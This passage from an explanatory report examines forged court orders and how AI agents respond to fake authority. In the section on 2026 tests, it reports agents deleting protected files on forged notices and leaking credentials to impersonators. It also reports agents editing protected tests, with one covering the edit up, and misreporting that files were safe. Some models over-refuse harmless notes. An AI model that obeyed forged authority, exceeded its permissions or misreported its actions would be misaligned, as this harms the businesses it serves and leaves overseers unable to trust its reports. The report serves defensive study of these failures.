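Volokh also counted about 700 orders that looked legitimate, sent between 2012 and October 2016. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* describes the suspect orders as close to 200 "out of 700", but Volokh's introduction counts them in addition to the 700, which would make them a little over a fifth of the total. That fraction is approximate because his count of forgeries includes some from after October 2016. The figures also cover attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and Volokh thinks Google spotted and ignored most of the forgeries. He told Lumen, though, that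 he might have caught only "the dumb forgers".

Forged court orders deceive people who don't search the court's own files, and Volokh's main advice is to always do so. The search has to include reading the order itself. Michael Arnstein, a jewellery seller, won a genuine order and then sent Google 11 more in the same case, which The Volokh Conspiracy reports were apparently forgeries with the judge's signature copied onto them. Other forgers took a real order and replaced one web address with another. Volokh admits he could have missed such a change where a court made its records hard to get, because there he checked only the docket, the court's list of filings.

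Searching court records does not expose a sham lawsuit, because the fraudster has deceived the judge into issuing a real order. Volokh suggests asking the author of the page, who may be able to say that nobody ever sued them. The marketplace agent could likewise ask the seller. Sealed orders are also hard to check, because a court will usually confirm only that the file is sealed. Volokh proposes that courts let anyone who holds a copy check whether it matches the original.

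Some people use false copyright claims instead of forged court orders to get material removed. American copyright law lets owners ask a website or search engine to remove copies of their work. Techdirt's *Terrible People Are Still Using Forged Court Orders To Disappear Content* (2023) reports that in 2023 someone signing as "Liam" used this procedure against Volokh's own article on takedown fraud, claiming to own the copyright. Google left the article up. The sender of a false copyright notice lies about owning the work but doesn't imitate an institution or forge a ruling, so the recipient needs to check who owns the work.

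In July 2021, three senators proposed the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021 to counter forged orders. *The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act* (2021), a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says that criminals had copied judges' signatures from scans of real orders and used them to trick companies into illegal wiretaps and content removals. The bill would have required digital signatures on orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content. These signatures let a recipient check who issued a document and whether anyone has changed it since. According to DigiCert's *New Senate Bill Proposes Digital Signatures for Sensitive Court Documents*, federal courts would have tried the system first, state and tribal courts would have had four years to follow once the standards were in place, and companies that refused unsigned orders would have had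 legal immunity.

The bill never became law. ProPublica's tracker lists its last major action as referral to the Judiciary Committee, on the day the senators introduced it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Signatures would have exposed Arnstein's copies and the swapped web addresses, but they would not have helped with emergency data requests, which need no court order, or with sham lawsuits, where the judge would have signed the order.

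### An unknown doctor on the telephone

These cases come from journalists, court files and one professor's search, so they don't show how often people obey a fake. Hofling, Brotzman, Dalrymple and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study of Nurse-Physician Relationships*, measured this for nurses. A caller using an invented name told each of 22 nurses that he was a doctor, asked the nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, and promised to sign the order later. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of it in the cabinet, with a label that listed a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Astroten was not on the approved list, and the hospital's rules forbade giving a drug in these circumstances. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it.

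According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the caller followed a script with fixed criteria for ending the call. The nurses therefore all faced much the same pressure. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students, ten of the nurses and all the students said they would not give the drug. People are evidently poor at predicting how they would respond to a suspicious order.

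The nurses in the experiment had no evidence of who was calling, and hospital rules barred even a real doctor from giving this order by telephone. So they skipped both authentication and authorization, although checking authorization required only remembering the rules and looking at the approved list.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson found nearly the opposite of Hofling's result. According to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of study notes on Get Revising, 2 of 18 nurses obeyed. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug, Valium, and could talk to colleagues, which Hofling's nurses could not do. Simply Psychology suggests that nurses who knew what an overdose would do found it easier to justify refusing.

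Both samples are small. Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the chance to consult, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. Medical culture may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies. Both results could be right, since Rank and Jacobson altered conditions that probably matter, though Simply Psychology takes the difference as a sign that Hofling's result is unreliable.

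The nurses in the later study may have been no better at spotting an impostor. They could recognise a dangerous order, whoever gave it, and Raz thinks danger is one of the reasons an instruction cannot exclude. The same ability would help the marketplace agent with a fake order to publish every customer's address. It would help much less with a fake order to delete one seller's account for counterfeiting, because real courts make such orders and the content doesn't look alarming.

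Consulting others might help with both, and fraudsters who impersonate officials often try to prevent it. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. It describes callers who keep victims on the phone and urge them not to tell family, banks or the police. An AI agent should be more cautious when an order tells it to consult nobody, although real courts and police sometimes demand secrecy too.

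### When software answers the request

Software should be better suited than people to searching court files. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day, according to KrebsOnSecurity. An agent could look up every court order it received and compare each web address in it with the original, a task so tedious that even Volokh did not always manage it. The agent could do this only for courts that put the full text online, which many do not.

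Call-backs do not get faster in the same way, because a clerk or police sergeant still has to answer, and thousands of agents ringing about every order would overwhelm them. An agent therefore needs permission to wait hours for an answer, even though it can reply in seconds. Most of the frauds above relied on urgency, and the marketplace agent will seldom face the phone company's dilemma, in which a delay might lead to someone's death.

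The clues that exposed the forgeries Volokh found will probably become less useful. A language model may be better than a tired reviewer at detecting a reference to a circuit judge in Los Angeles, which has none, but a forger can use a similar model to correct such mistakes before sending the order.

AI agents also have a harder time getting useful advice from colleagues. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could talk to people with experience of their own, whereas a second copy of the same model, reading the same notice, is likely to make the same mistake. The agent would do better to ask someone at the marketplace who knows the seller. This uniformity also makes a successful forgery more valuable, because a fake that fools a widely used model could work at every business that relies on it before anyone notices, while one that fools a human reviewer may fail with the next. Shared warnings like those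 Kodex provides could limit the damage, as long as the agents also check who sent them. Otherwise, a seller facing a real court order could circulate a false warning that it is a forgery.

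## How AI agents respond to fake authority in tests

In 2026 several teams gave AI agents false claims of authority and recorded what the agents did. The supposed authorities were mostly system administrators, developers, owners and managers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how agents would respond to a forged court order. They show which kinds of claims agents act on and what, if anything, agents check first.

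### One forged notice and 45 models

The largest test comes from Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The agent manages files, can delete directories, and consults notes stored in its memory before acting. One note told it to preserve a project directory. Leong planted a second note that told it to delete that directory. The planted note was styled as an official notice, with a heading that claimed special priority. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, so the agent had to choose between the original note and the forged one.

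Leong revised the paper in October 2026 and withdrew the first version's main claims, including one about models that recognised a forgery and obeyed it anyway. The results still stand, but only for this one notice.

Leong ran the test at least 150 times on each of 46 endpoints, the names under which providers offer their models, and got usable results from 45. Of these, 18 called the deletion tool in at least 98% of trials, and 22 never called it. The official heading often determined whether a model deleted the directory. GPT-4.1, for example, deleted it in every trial with the heading and in none when the same instruction came without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, deleted the directory in 62% of trials even without the heading.

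Newer models generally obeyed fake authority less often. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models obeyed every time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, two of the three GPT-5.6 models and all eight Claude models never did. But GPT-5.4 always obeyed, and the older GPT-5 never did. DeepSeek-R1's score of zero is uninformative because it made no tool calls at all, whether or not the notice claimed any authority.

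A model that ignored this notice might still obey a calmer one. GPT-5.5 never deleted anything when the notice claimed emergency powers to override other instructions. It deleted the files in 80.7% of trials when Leong substituted a calm notice that claimed routine approval, and in 84% when the request claimed no authority. None of these versions offered proof, so GPT-5.5 was apparently reacting to the emergency notice's alarming style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ignored the original notice, but it obeyed in 69.3% of trials when the deletion looked like another routine task. A competent forger of court orders would also use a calm style, because real courts do.

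### What counts as obeying

Leong tested how much the wording mattered by running 50 forged notices, which varied in tone, length and supposed source, ten times on each of 29 endpoints. The 14,294 valid trials give three averages, depending on what counts as obeying the notice.

| What counts as obeying | Average across endpoints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the protected directory by name | 1.21% | 0.5% to 2.1% |
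| Deleting that directory, something inside it, or a folder that contains it | 12.9% | 6.6% to 20.1% |
| Any use of the deletion tool | 20.2% | 11.4% to 29.9% |

The gap between the first two rows comes from trials in which the agent deleted too much. None of the 50 notices named a directory, so the agent had to pick one, and it usually picked the parent folder, which contained the protected directory. On an ordinary computer, emptying the parent folder would destroy the protected files too. The scoring rule, which Leong fixed before collecting the data, required the protected directory's name, so it counted these trials as refusals. GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 0.8% of trials by that rule, and in 80% when emptying the parent folder also counted as obeying.

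The agents usually reported the large deletion but often misdescribed its effect. Two other models judged what the agents had written in 1,647 of the parent-folder trials. In 94% of these trials, the agent reported deleting the workspace, a parent folder or all files. In 62%, both judges found that the agent reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected directory was safe. The marketplace agent would make the same mistake if it reported deleting a seller's whole account but told its employer that it had preserved the one listing a court wanted as evidence.

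The 12.9% figure is the most useful of the three because the note was meant to protect the files, and deleting the parent folder destroys them. However, Leong chose this rule after seeing the data, and no files existed because the test used a simulated system that reported success whatever the agent tried to delete. Results also varied widely around the average. Under this rule, eight of the 29 endpoints never obeyed, and 13 obeyed in more than 5% of trials.

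### Stricter instructions and other changes

In another test, Leong gave the agent read-only access and told it not to delete anything. GPT-5.1 wrote 50 new notices, which Leong ran without reading to avoid favouring those that looked likely to work. Fifteen models received each notice ten times. They called the deletion tool in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those. The other 14 models met the standard for resistance that Leong had set beforehand, which was calling the tool in clearly less than 10% of trials. GPT-5.5 met it only on a later rerun, because its original trials had all been technical errors that the software recorded as refusals.

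The prohibition on deletion may not explain the low rate, because the wording of the notices had also changed. A smaller experiment on five models varied the two separately. o4-mini obeyed the original notice in 96% of trials without the prohibition and in 40.5% with it. It never obeyed the new notices, with or without the prohibition.

Obedience also varied with the format of the conversation. GPT-4.1-mini obeyed GPT-5.1's notices in 28.8% of trials when the conversation ended with the contents of the agent's memory, and in 5.2% when it ended with a message from the user. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 19.2% and 54.8%. The two formats differed in other ways, so the position of the user's message may not be the cause. In the first format, Gemini 3 Flash Preview obeyed no forged notices, but it also carried out none of the 50 deletions it had been authorised to make, so the result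 is not evidence of good judgment.

Results may also change over time. GPT-5.4 always obeyed in July 2026 and never did on 19 August, though Leong used a different script and wording the second time. GPT-4.1 offers a cleaner comparison, because providers can run slightly different versions of it under the same name. In the same experimental condition, one version obeyed in 16 of 74 trials and another in 1 of 126. A marketplace that tested its agent against forged orders in spring could not assume the same result in autumn, even if the model's name had not changed.

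### Permissions, reasons and polite requests

A forger can give the agent a reason to do something or claim to have lifted the rule against it. Leong compared these approaches with three models whose instructions allowed them only to read files. In every trial a user asked for a deletion, and only the note in the agent's memory varied. When a false note claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models deleted in 53 of 150 trials. They never deleted when a note of the same length gave an operational reason for the deletion, when the note forbade deletion, or when there was no note.

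The three models differed widely. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 deletions, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none. GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour was partly correct, because it distinguished between a reason and permission much as a careful employee would. A good reason for deleting files doesn't entitle anyone to delete them, but real permission does. The model's mistake was to act on the permission without establishing who had given it, which is a failure of authentication.

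A forger may not need to claim authority when no rule forbids the requested action. Leong gave ten endpoints a message from a colleague with no stated role, who asked for a directory to be cleared and said it held only old scratch files. The system prompt permitted deletion, and the memory held no note about preserving anything. Eight endpoints obeyed in every trial, o3 in 132 of 150, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71 of 150. Six endpoints obeyed the colleague more often than they obeyed a forged official notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, obeyed the colleague in all 150 trials and ignored the official notice in all 150.

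Leong does not treat this as a failure in itself, since an agent allowed to delete files breaks no rule by granting a polite request. But some of these agents would have followed almost any note, so obeying a fake notice doesn't always mean deferring to authority.

The two experiments have conflicting implications for the marketplace. If its agent will delete accounts at a colleague's request, a rival seller can pose as someone from the legal department and has no need to forge a court order. The marketplace could require a court ruling before deleting any account. Posing as a colleague would then no longer be enough, but a forged ruling would become the kind of false permission that GPT-4.1-mini accepted every time.

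### Forged permission to edit a protected test

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how newer models respond to false permission when breaking a rule is the only way to finish the job. Each of seven software repair tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the tests. In some episodes, the opening message included a note, supposedly signed by the person in charge, that gave the agent permission to change them. Nothing corroborated the note, and the instructions remained the same.

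GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each worked in three setups. In the first, a strict instruction spelled out the ban, and the agent had limited tools and could change a file only by composing a formal patch. The second used the same instruction but gave the agent a command line and a text editor. The third combined limited tools with wording from an existing benchmark, which bans changes to the tests and tells the agent to stop if it finds a flawed one. The table gives the number of episodes with the forged permission in which the agent edited a protected test.

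| Model | Strict instruction, limited tools | Strict instruction, open tools | Benchmark wording, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

Two edits in seven episodes is a very small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 64%. Sol also considered the edit more often with open tools, in five episodes compared with one, and Zhang suggests that easier tools may help turn a thought into an action. That is plausible, but even if the tools had no effect on the edits, both of the edits in Sol's 14 strict episodes would occur with open tools about 23% of the time.

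The evidence that the forged permission itself mattered is somewhat better. Zhang also ran 150 episodes without it, including some in which the agent read that another agent had edited the tests and gone unpunished. No model edited a test in those episodes, compared with three edits in the 52 episodes with the permission. If the permission had no effect, the chance of all three edits falling in those 52 episodes would be less than 2%. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the episodes as independent, even though they reuse the same seven tasks.

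The models that left the tests alone responded to the note in different ways. Fable rejected it because a message from that source could not override the standing restriction, and under the strict instruction it reported the problem to a human in all 13 episodes. Gemini tended to treat the note as an attack and refused to continue. Sol weighed the claimed permission against the ban, and in one episode it first searched the software's public history for outside evidence, although a record of code changes was unlikely to show whether anyone had given permission.

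Gemini edited the protected test once and restored it on the next turn, so the files looked untouched at the end. Zhang caught the edit by recording every action. An agent that sent out a seller's records on a forged order could not undo the disclosure as easily.

### Identity checks that a model invents

The three models that accepted a false developer in Abbas and Xu's experiment relied on a quiz they had written and marked themselves, and one of them, Qwen, welcomed the impostor back to the team. A quiz can establish identity only if the examiner knows the right answers and an impostor doesn't. A chat model with no access to company records cannot meet both conditions, because an impostor could have read the same public documents the model learned from, and the model has no way to mark answers that are secret. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and private details of its own deployment,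 received a dense technical reply, and judged it consistent with what a developer would know. It could assess whether the reply sounded expert, but it had nothing to check the reply against.

Harder questions would not help, because the agent has no earlier record to check the answers against. A bank can ask a caller for a password because it stored the password when the customer opened the account. The marketplace agent could repeat the same circular check by asking a supposed court clerk for the judge's name, the filing date and the relevant statute, and then deciding that the answers sounded right, even though anyone who had read the public case file could supply them.

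The false developer gained no privileges because the model's verdict, "verified", was only text in a conversation. The software around a chat model decides what each user can access, and here it did not use the verdict. Abbas and Xu stress that this protection disappears if an application copies the model's verdict into its records or uses it to decide which tools to allow.

Accepting the developer did change what Llama claimed about itself. It said it could see its own settings and was running on cloud servers, when it was running on a Windows computer. Abbas and Xu classify these claims as inventions rather than leaks. Their experiment gives one outcome for each model, so it shows that the circular check can happen but not how often.

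### A copied name and a supposed team lead

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, files and Discord access. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, a memory and tools. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for things that only its owner should get. Discord accounts have a permanent ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash detected that the ID was wrong and refused.

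The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange in that channel and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. In a later trial, an impostor used the same method to make Ash email its whole contact list a defamatory warning about a named person.

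Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before this attempt succeeded, so the case does not show how often such attacks work. It is still informative because Ash could clearly tell a real account from a copied name, but lacked the owner's ID in the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the ID into the agent's permanent instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without stable IDs.

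In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis built an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy and connected it to a company inbox filled with realistic but fake data. An email then arrived from someone claiming to be Dan, the team lead, who said he needed access to a test system because of an urgent technical problem. Pinchy could have detected the impersonation because the email came from an outside Gmail account, not Dan's company address. Instead, it searched the inbox and replied with cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins.

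Varonis ran the test with two sets of instructions. One covered only productivity, while the other also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify senders before acting on their requests. Pinchy gave away the credentials under both, and afterwards acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had broken the policy. A calmer request, for a customer list to use in a presentation, also worked under both sets of instructions and exposed the details of 247 customers.

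Pinchy was much better at spotting technical deception. When a malicious application asked for access through Google's real sign-in page, Pinchy traced where the sign-in would lead, judged the site suspicious and stopped. The models that Varonis tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also consistently recognised attempts to impersonate Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud service. Varonis concludes that agents are good at spotting suspicious links but don't know enough about how colleagues normally behave. This contrast is suggestive at most, because Varonis sells security products and describes four scenarios without saying how often it repeated them.

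AI agents seem better at recognizing fake authority when they can compare it with a genuine source. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler tested 26 models against two fraudulent websites it had found in use. On one site, four models made a payment demanded in fake software documentation. The other site imitated a cryptocurrency service and contained hidden text saying it was the authoritative version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated this site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model was fooled when Zscaler supplied the genuine site.

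### Suspicion is not verification

Leong's most striking withdrawn claim was that GPT-4.1-mini had detected the forged authority in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files anyway in 99.3%. The detection score came from a search for phrases such as those about fabricated claims, but GPT-4.1-mini had mostly used them to say that it saw no sign of fabrication. Leong repeated the experiment in October and had two other models judge all 150 responses. There was no response in which both judges found that GPT-4.1-mini had called the notice a fake. It had considered whether the notice was genuine, found it plausible and deleted the files.

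Models that do express doubt usually don't carry out the request. In another experiment, Leong told agents on ten endpoints to look for false claims of authority before doing anything else. They deleted files in 509 of 3,000 trials, and they had also expressed doubt in only 25 of those. So a developer might reasonably hope to protect an agent by telling it to be suspicious.

The agent's doubt depended heavily on how Leong asked for it. When one instruction told the agent to report fabricated claims, GPT-4.1-mini voiced doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in six. A longer instruction asked whether the claims seemed authentic or fabricated and told the agent to proceed afterwards. With that instruction and the same forged notices, it voiced no doubt and deleted files every time.

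Some models also doubted messages they had no reason to doubt. When asked to report fabricated claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 voiced doubt about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 101. An agent that doubts everything it reads will refuse forged court orders, but its refusals don't show which orders are forged. Leong wants the check done outside the model because a model cannot tell from a note alone whether the claimed authority is real.

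Shapira and colleagues found that agents can be suspicious of a message without checking it properly. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly identified the email as manipulation. But to confirm this, they messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and an impostor using that account would also have said yes. The police requests that deceived Discord, the company, exploited the same kind of trust in a genuine account.

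Doug and Mira then congratulated each other for reaching the same conclusion. Since both ran on the same model and trusted the same account, their agreement added very little support for it. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, reasoning that an attacker could control it. That reasoning is sound against an attacker, but an owner who really had lost both accounts would have had no way to prove their identity to the agents.

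### Tests without genuine rulings

None of these studies sent an agent a forged court order or a fake decision from a regulator. Leong's experiments came closest. The agent had to preserve files under a genuine legal hold, a duty to keep material that may be needed as evidence, and a forger posed as a technical administrator to get the agent to break it. The marketplace agent's forger instead falsely claims legal authority.

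No one yet knows whether a court's name would make agents more or less likely to obey. Newer models resist crude override notices, which is encouraging, but that resistance may not carry over to fake court orders. While developers have good reason to train against override notices because they resemble known attacks, an order to remove counterfeit goods looks like mail that any large marketplace routinely receives. However, a court order gives a cautious agent more to check than a note from "Dan" does, since there is often a case file to look up and a court office to ask.

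The tests also mainly count one kind of error, which is obeying forged authority. An agent that refused every request would score perfectly against forged notices and do little harm in a test about deleting files. In a marketplace, the same agent would also refuse genuine court orders and put the company in contempt of court. Leong's trials with authorised deletions partly address this problem, and they showed that at least one model's refusals were meaningless. No study here gave an agent a mixture of genuine and forged rulings and counted both kinds of error.

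Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could fill an inbox with real, altered, expired and invented court orders, give the agent access to the court's records, and note whether it looked up each order before acting. Whether the agent checks may matter most, because Pinchy sent the passwords even though it had access to Dan's real address and instructions to verify him.

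## How an agent can check where a ruling came from

Pinchy could have exposed the false team lead by comparing two email addresses. The marketplace agent would find a court order harder to check because it may never have dealt with the court before and would have to find out which addresses, keys or records belong to the court. Computer scientists worked out the logic for doing this before language models existed, for file servers that had to determine whose requests they were handling.

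### When a channel speaks for a court

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts from the fact that no person or institution reaches a computer directly. A judge's decision arrives over a channel, such as a network connection, an email account or a signing key. The computer observes only the message and the channel it came over, and has to infer from these whether the judge sent it.

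The inference depends on one relation. A channel C "speaks for" an institution A if anyone who receives a statement over C can treat it as A's own. With ⇒ standing for "speaks for" and s for the statement, the rule is:

if C ⇒ A, and C says s, then A says s

"A says s" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that the computer may proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A has never seen the words. A court's signing key can therefore "say" something without any judge knowing about it.

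The agent still needs a reason to believe that C speaks for the court. According to Lampson and colleagues, the only good reason is that the court, or someone who already speaks for it, has told us so. They call this the handoff rule:

if B ⇒ A, and B says (C ⇒ A), then C ⇒ A

A court registrar could use it to announce a new signing key, but a "brand protection agency" claiming to act for the court could not, because nothing shows that the agency spoke for the court before it wrote. The agent has only the agency's word for what the court said, and the paper notes that whoever quotes someone "could be mistaken or lying".

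In this simple form, the relation grants too much authority. If a clerk's key speaks for the court, it does so on everything, and the handoff rule would let the clerk authorize someone else to do the same. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that the general rule is too powerful, especially when A is a group, and suggest limiting it by subject. A channel might speak for someone only about one file, or only for read requests. A clerk's key could speak for the court only about filing dates, and a judge's key only about orders in that judge's own cases. For a panel of judges, the theory has a joint form in which a statement counts only if every member makes it.

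### Working through the marketplace's notice

Suppose the notice arrives as a digitally signed PDF, and the marketplace has already installed a key belonging to the justice ministry, which certifies the keys of the country's courts. The installed key is a trust anchor, meaning the agent relies on it without further proof. Let s be the order to delete the seller's account.

| Step | Statement | Why the agent may accept it |
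|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ministry key ⇒ court | The marketplace assumed it when it installed the key |
| 2 | Ministry key says (court key ⇒ court) | The certificate attached to the order carries the ministry's signature |
| 3 | Court key ⇒ court | Handoff rule, from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Court key says s | The signature on the order matches the court key |
| 5 | Court says s | From steps 3 and 4 |

A forger can also sign an order, using a home-made key and certificate that falsely identify the key as the court's. The signature will match, but the ministry hasn't signed the certificate, so the check fails at step 2. An agent that reports "valid signature" after checking only step 4 has confirmed only that somebody signed the file.

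An agent that reasons this way cannot establish that a ruling in an ordinary email came from the court. It knows that an email account says that the court says s. To conclude that the court says s, it would need to know that the account speaks for the court, and the only support for that is inside the message. The seal, the case number and the official tone are also part of what the account says, so making them more convincing does not help a forger against this agent.

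Step 1 remains an assumption, and it gives the ministry a lot of power. Lampson and colleagues point out that anyone trusted to certify a court's key can impersonate the court by certifying their own key as the court's. That risk is small in most countries, but a marketplace might consider it larger where the government is openly fighting its judges.

Step 5 settles authentication but not authorization, which Lampson and colleagues leave to a guard that consults a list of permissions. The agent's guard would still have to check whether this court can decide about this account. The conclusion of step 5 also expires as soon as any of its premises does. If the court's certificate expires in March, the agent can't rely on step 5 in April without a new certificate.

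### What a signature proves

To sign an order, the court's software computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file, and combines it with a private key that only the court should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters one digit of the account number, the digest changes and the check fails.

A signed order is also as reliable when a stranger forwards it as when the court emails it, because nobody can change the file without invalidating the signature. But the signature doesn't show who used the private key. If a thief has a clerk's login that can sign orders, the thief's forged orders will pass verification too.

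**Certificate chains** extend the check to courts unknown to the marketplace. One authority vouches for a second, which vouches for a third, and the agent follows the chain back to an anchor it already holds. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, the chain runs up from the checker's own authority to the nearest shared one and then down again. A rule stops a distant authority from vouching for one closer to the checker. Under this rule, a foreign ministry could certify its own courts but not those of the marketplace's country.

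The web's certificate system is looser because browsers trust many certificate companies, most of which can vouch for almost any website. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and used its systems to issue a false certificate for Google's domains. A chain of certificates is only as reliable as the most careless authority the agent accepts, and the agent can't tell from a complete, valid chain which authority has been careless.

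**Revocation** cancels certificates whose keys can no longer be trusted. A certifier can publish a list of cancelled certificates, or an online service can confirm every few hours that a certificate is still valid. Lampson and colleagues combine a certifier that issues long-lived certificates and stays offline, where it is hard to attack, with an online service that countersigns them for short periods. Someone who breaks into the online service can delay a cancellation but can't create a false certificate. The agent remains exposed from the time a key is stolen until somebody notices the theft.

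Revocation lists do not cover an order that an appeal court has overturned, because the key that signed the order is still valid. The agent can learn about the appeal only from the court's records.

**Replay** means sending a genuine message again. For example, a court might order the marketplace to freeze a payout, then lift the freeze a month later. A rival could then resend the first order. The usual defences are timestamps, sequence numbers and numbers that the recipient accepts only once. Lampson and colleagues note that repeating a fact such as "this key is the court's" does no harm if the fact is recent, but a system must carry out a command at most once. An order to delete an account is a command, so the agent should keep a list of the orders it has already carried out.

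Short expiry times work well for messages between machines but badly for court orders. A machine can reject any message more than five minutes old, but a judgment may bind people for years, and the marketplace may first receive it months after the judge signed it. So the agent can't treat an order's age as a sign of replay, and has to look up whether the order is still in force.

### Systems that exist in 2026

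Several systems already offer parts of this, but none was built to let software recognise any ruling from any institution.

| System | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open | Coverage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed government documents | The file is the one the publisher signed | Whether the text is still in force | The US Government Publishing Office signs official PDFs such as bills and statutes. Many court orders carry only a typed or scanned signature. |
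| Qualified electronic seals under EU law | The named organisation sealed the file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether that organisation had the power to decide | Every EU member state must recognise them, but no general duty makes every court or agency use them. |
| Court dockets | The court has this entry in its records | Sealed cases, and the exact wording where the full text is not online | PACER covers American federal appellate, district and bankruptcy courts. State courts run their own systems, of varying completeness. |
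| Email domain checks | The domain in the sender's address authorised the message | Who was using the account | Common among large senders. A 2017 US directive made them compulsory for federal civilian agencies, which leaves out courts and local police. |
| C2PA content credentials | Who attached a history to a file, and whether the file has changed since | Whether the history is honest or complete | Some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators. Many websites strip the credentials out. |

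The European seal comes closest to what the marketplace needs. Under EU law, organisations use seals where people use signatures, so a seal can identify the court without the agent knowing any clerk by name. For a qualified seal, which must meet the strictest requirements, the law presumes that the stated origin is correct. Each member state publishes a list of approved providers, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists, so a marketplace in Lisbon can start from the Commission's list to check a seal from Riga.

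But any legal person can obtain a seal, including a private company. A firm registered as "Commerce Tribunal Ltd" could properly seal its decisions. The seal would prove that the firm issued them, but the agent would still need to know that the firm is not a court.

Email checks work at the level of the domain. SPF lists the servers allowed to send a domain's mail, DKIM adds a signature from the domain, and DMARC ties the results to the address the reader sees. The email a stalker sent to Verizon from ProtonMail could have passed all three, since it really did come from ProtonMail. The checks help only if the agent compares the domain with one it already knows to be the court's. Messages from the hacked police accounts used to deceive Discord would have passed even that kind of comparison.

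Content credentials, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are signed records of how someone made and edited a file. They could help the agent check a photograph of allegedly fake handbags. They add little for the order itself, because a credential on a scanned letter may show only which program produced the scan, not who wrote the letter.

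### Looking the ruling up

The agent can look up the ruling in the court's own register instead of examining what the sender supplied. Lampson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for certificates between "push", where the sender presents them, and "pull", where the receiver fetches them from a database. A signed certificate proves the same thing either way, and the database needn't be trustworthy, because a tampered certificate would fail its signature check.

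If the docket is unsigned, the agent relies on its connection to the register, so it must get the court's web address from somewhere other than the notice. The sender controls both the links and the telephone numbers in the notice, so a call-back also needs a number from an independent source.

| | Checking the signed notice | Looking it up in the register | Calling a known number |
|---|---|---|---|
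| Catches an altered order | Yes | Only if the full text is there | Only if the clerk compares the text |
| Catches an order since overturned | No | Usually | Usually |
| Works for a sealed case | Yes | Rarely | Partly, as a clerk may confirm only that a file exists |
| Works for an emergency police request | Only if the police sign their requests | No, since no court is involved | Yes |
| Time needed | Less than a second | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days |

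An agent checking a court's register could easily mistake a party's filing for a ruling. When American lawyers file a motion, they often attach a "proposed order" for the judge to sign. It looks like an order and is kept in the court's file, and the federal filing system prints the case number and filing date across the top of each page, as it does with any filing. A rival who has sued the seller could therefore send the marketplace a proposed order with a genuine court stamp. The agent has to check that the docket records the document as the judge's decision and not as a party's filing.

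A missing entry is weaker evidence of forgery than it seems, because the clerk may not have entered yesterday's order yet, or the case may be sealed. The agent should report that it could not confirm the order, not that the order is false. Lampson and colleagues want systems to be "fail-secure", meaning that a breakdown may cause a wrong refusal but never a wrong permission. That rule is sensible for file servers, but refusing a genuine order has legal consequences for the marketplace, so the agent should send the case to a person when a lookup fails.

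A second check helps only if it could succeed where the first one failed. When Doug and Mira suspected that an impostor had taken over a Discord account, they checked by asking that same account. Similarly, a thief with a clerk's login might both email the marketplace and post the order on the docket. Telephoning the judge's chambers would probably expose that fraud, but checking the docket again would not.

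### A procedure found by trial and error

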